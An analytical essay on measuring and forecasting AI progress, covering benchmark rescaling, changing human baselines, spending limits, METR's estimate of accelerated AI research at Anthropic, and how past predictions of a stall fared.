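The way researchers measure progress usually changes over a long trend. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles, with the test organisers' standard software and 99.9% with a different setup. A chart that switched from one setup to the other would show a 37-point rise without any new model.

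Changing the questions can also hide progress. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, an average over many tests, level with its predecessor. The firm then changed the tests in the index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that by November the same model scored about 57 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5 points higher. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's September score with GPT-6.2 Astra's November score would show a gain of about one point instead of five.

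The September tie didn't mean every skill had stalled. GPT-6 Astra scored seven points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the firm's coding index, gaining 19 points on one part and losing 4 on another.

New tests start with low scores because their makers want room for improvement. In *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a test of work in fields such as chip design and finance, the best model scored 12%. A drop from 98% on an old test to 12% on a new one doesn't show that models have become worse. When the makers also remove questions that current models can answer, as with Humanity's Last Exam, the next gains will look larger than they are.

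Elo scores have no upper limit, but a new reference model changes the scale. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led Artificial Analysis' GDPval-AA ranking with 1890 points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads a later edition with 1866, but the lower score doesn't mean it is weaker, because the two editions use different scales.

Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the professionals in GDPval with increasingly strong models as the old comparison becomes too easy. If the new reference is a model that wins 85% of its comparisons with professionals, the win rate of any equally strong model will drop from 85% to 50% when the reference changes. Researchers can connect the two series by running both comparisons for a while and adding the log-odds.

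The human comparison group can change too. Suppose a model's average score rises from 70 to 80 in two years, while the average for people, who now use chatbots, rises from 60 to 78. The model's lead shrinks from ten points to two, even though its own score has risen by ten. To measure the model's progress, researchers should keep the old human answers as the baseline and have the same kind of raters judge old and new model answers together.

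### What could keep progress going

A forecast needs evidence about what causes progress as well as the past trend. One cause is money, which buys computing power. Carlini estimates that the most expensive training run cost a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and a few tens of millions five years later, a thousandfold increase. Another five years at that rate would bring the cost to tens of billions by 2029, and five more to tens of trillions by 2034, a large share of everything the world produces in a year. Spending therefore can't keep growing at that rate for long, though models could still improve if developers learned to use computing power more efficiently.

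How soon spending slows depends partly on revenue. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Part of this speed-up came from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total. Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three to four times, so the combined rate would have risen even if neither company had sped up. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026), Anthropic's revenue then grew 47% in one quarter, which would be 4.7 times in a year. That is still very fast, but less than half its earlier rate.

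Training data could also become scarce. Models can produce their own data in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the results, but a eulogy or a business strategy is harder to check. Progress could therefore slow in some kinds of work and continue in others, and an average over all of them would hide the difference.

Research effort matters because the easiest improvements usually come first. Suppose one improvement takes 100 researcher-years, the next takes 150 and the one after that 225. A lab that starts with 100 researchers can make one improvement a year only if it grows by half each year. A lab that stays at 100 will need one year for the first improvement, a year and a half for the second and two and a quarter years for the third.

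AI can supply some of this extra effort. But if AI doubled each researcher's output once and then helped no further, the lab with 100 researchers would need six months for the first improvement, nine for the second and over 13 for the third. By then it would be slower than it was before AI helped. AI's help has to keep growing to prevent a slowdown in this example.

#### How much AI helps researchers

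Direct measurements of this help are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. The argument depends on a line of code being as good as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

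Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, and every project needs fixed amounts of both. Then even instant coding could only double the number of projects and the amount of code. If code has instead risen eightfold, each project must now use at least four times as much. The extra code could be very valuable or nearly worthless. One reply to Kwa describes testing more product ideas at a lower cost but finding good ones about as often as before.

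In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. That would be a 25% increase in a year, after about 54% the year before. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these estimates, and people's guesses about their own productivity are weak evidence. But if the estimates and forecast are roughly right, AI's help is still growing, though more slowly.

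### Is progress speeding up?

The most detailed outside study of how fast one developer is improving its models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

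Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

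Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate covers tasks with clear answers, and many of the tests are close to saturation. The estimate is good evidence that Anthropic's models are still improving on such tasks, moderate evidence that they are improving faster than before, and weak evidence about how much faster.

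Part of the disagreement about the pace is over wording. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in Google DeepMind's own work. It also found that AI now does some parts of the research but humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that the company's internal measure of ability had risen at a steady rate, and that Google credited its new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

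A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. In an interview covered by The News International (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18 (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). But the number of releases is a poor measure of progress, because the models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth.

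These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. METR studied a different company and used a different measure. Google's two statements can also both be true, because AI can be a major factor in a lab's gains without making them come faster. In the example where each improvement takes 50% more work than the last, AI's help could be what keeps the pace steady. The safety report is probably the better guide to Google's pace, since it is a formal assessment and the interview gave no measurement. Neither account describes a lab that had stalled by late 2026.

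### The best case for each side

People who expect progress to continue can point to technologies that help improve themselves. Carlini's example is computer chips, because engineers used each generation of computers to design the next. METR's findings suggest that something similar has begun in AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Language models have also improved in areas as different as mathematics, games and office work, so the gains are unlikely to depend on a single technique. Nobody has identified a limit on language models comparable to the physical laws that stop a hot-air balloon from reaching the moon.

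The best argument for expecting a stall is that developers have achieved much of this progress by rapidly increasing their spending, which can't go on. Carlini compares it to the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget was 0.1% in 1958. It rose tenfold in three years and then fourfold in the next four. In the mid-1960s, someone might reasonably have expected the trend to lead to bases on the moon and astronauts on Mars. But within about five years NASA's share had halved, and it never recovered. This happened because the public was no longer willing to pay for such rapid growth, not because the programme had reached a technical limit.

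Someone who expects a stall can also argue that tests exaggerate how far models have come. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that ordinary tests favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for particular tests. The researchers gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

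That is strong evidence of a gap between tests and jobs, but only weak evidence of a stall, since a gap can exist while models are closing it. In an earlier and smaller attempt to automate one Epoch researcher's job, AI failed every task. The scoring was different, so comparing that result with the 65% doesn't show how much models improved, but it gives little reason to think they stalled.

The case for continued progress looks stronger for the next year, because the main causes of progress are visible and still operating. Over five or ten years, the argument about spending matters much more, and the current trend is weak evidence of whether AI's help will grow fast enough to make up for slower spending.

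### Past predictions of a stall

People have predicted a stall many times, and some of their predictions were clear enough to check. *A Bear Case*, an essay from March 2025, argued that no known way of improving models would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

| Prediction in March 2025 | What happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would bring subtle improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps" | GPT-6 Astra nearly completed FrontierMath Tier 4, and OpenAI says it had already helped to solve long-standing open problems |
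| AI would probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, though it might take years | In April 2026 the best OpenAI model still scored only 52.4% on the easier tiers |
| Reports of AI producing innovations on its own would turn out to be misleading or selective | An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and mathematicians checked the proof |
| Training on checked results would not carry over much to tasks that are hard to check | Unclear, because models have improved at such tasks but developers rarely say which training was responsible |
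| Models would be useful tools in the 2030s but not general intelligence | Still open |

The first and third predictions failed. The first was based on the assumption that GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would be vastly larger versions of GPT-4. OpenAI may have improved them in other ways, but the predicted result was still wrong. The second prediction was too optimistic about AI, so the essay was not simply biased against it. The essay also included an exception, that the other predictions might no longer hold if AI solved mathematics. After the results of 2026, anyone who still relies on the essay's last prediction needs to explain why that exception doesn't apply.

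In the same month, Carlini listed four things people might believe models can't do, and noted that models had already partly managed three of them: learning from only a few examples, producing better work than their training data, and reasoning for more than a fixed number of steps. The fourth was producing new knowledge. The unit distance proof is new knowledge on any ordinary reading, though much of it fits Carlini's warning that "new" ideas are often old ones applied to different problems.

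These failures don't show that the next prediction will fail. If ability follows the S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000, a prediction of a stall made in any of the first seven years will be wrong, but the same prediction made in the tenth will be right. The failed predictions also add no evidence beyond the trend, because each one failed when models improved, and the trend already includes that improvement.

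An old rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how little a perfect record can settle. Suppose the chance of a stall is the same every year, but we know nothing else about it. After $n$ years without a stall, the chance of one within the next $k$ years is

$$\frac{k}{n + k + 1}$$

After six years without a stall, the rule gives a 12.5% chance of one in the next year and a 42% chance of one within the next five. It leaves out everything we know about money, data and research, so it is unsuitable as a forecast. But it shows that even after predictions of a stall have failed six years in a row, there can still be a substantial chance that a later one comes true.

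A failed prediction of a stall counts more against the reasoning behind it than against other arguments for a stall. If someone predicted a stall because models could never exceed their training data, the failure counts against that reason, but not against the argument that slower spending will cause a stall, since spending may not have slowed yet.

### What should change a forecast

Carlini advises people who believe in a limit to name in advance the result that would change their minds. The advice also applies to people who expect progress to continue. Otherwise it is too easy to dismiss each new result as a meaningless test score or a temporary setback.

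How much a new result should change a forecast depends on how much more likely that result is during a stall than otherwise. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a stall has begun, which is odds of 1 to 4. If a disappointing new model has a 60% chance of appearing during a stall and a 30% chance otherwise, seeing one should double the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. Three disappointing models from three developers would raise the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, but only if their results were independent. If all three were scored on the same saturated test, their results should raise the odds much less.

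A small improvement from one model can wrongly suggest a slowdown. In March 2025, Carlini and *A Bear Case* both reasonably treated GPT-4.5's small improvement over GPT-4 as a possible sign of one. Eighteen months later, GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed a mathematics test created since then.

| Observation | How it should change the forecast |
|---|---|
| Log-odds gains shrink over several generations of models, from several developers, on tests with plenty of room left | A stall becomes much more likely, especially if spending and research effort are still growing |
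| One developer releases a disappointing model | Slightly more likely |
| A score flattens above 95% | Hardly any change |
| Spending on computing power falls, and efficiency doesn't improve | More likely, after a delay |
| Gains continue although spending has stopped growing | Less likely |
| AI makes major research contributions on its own, and measured progress speeds up | Less likely |
| Models keep improving at real jobs that no program can grade | A stall in everyday usefulness becomes less likely |

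Most of these observations require the same tests, settings and human answers over several years, which few organisations maintain. To recognise a stall, a researcher should keep a private set of hard questions, test each new model on it in the same way, and replace the questions before the best score gets close to the ceiling.
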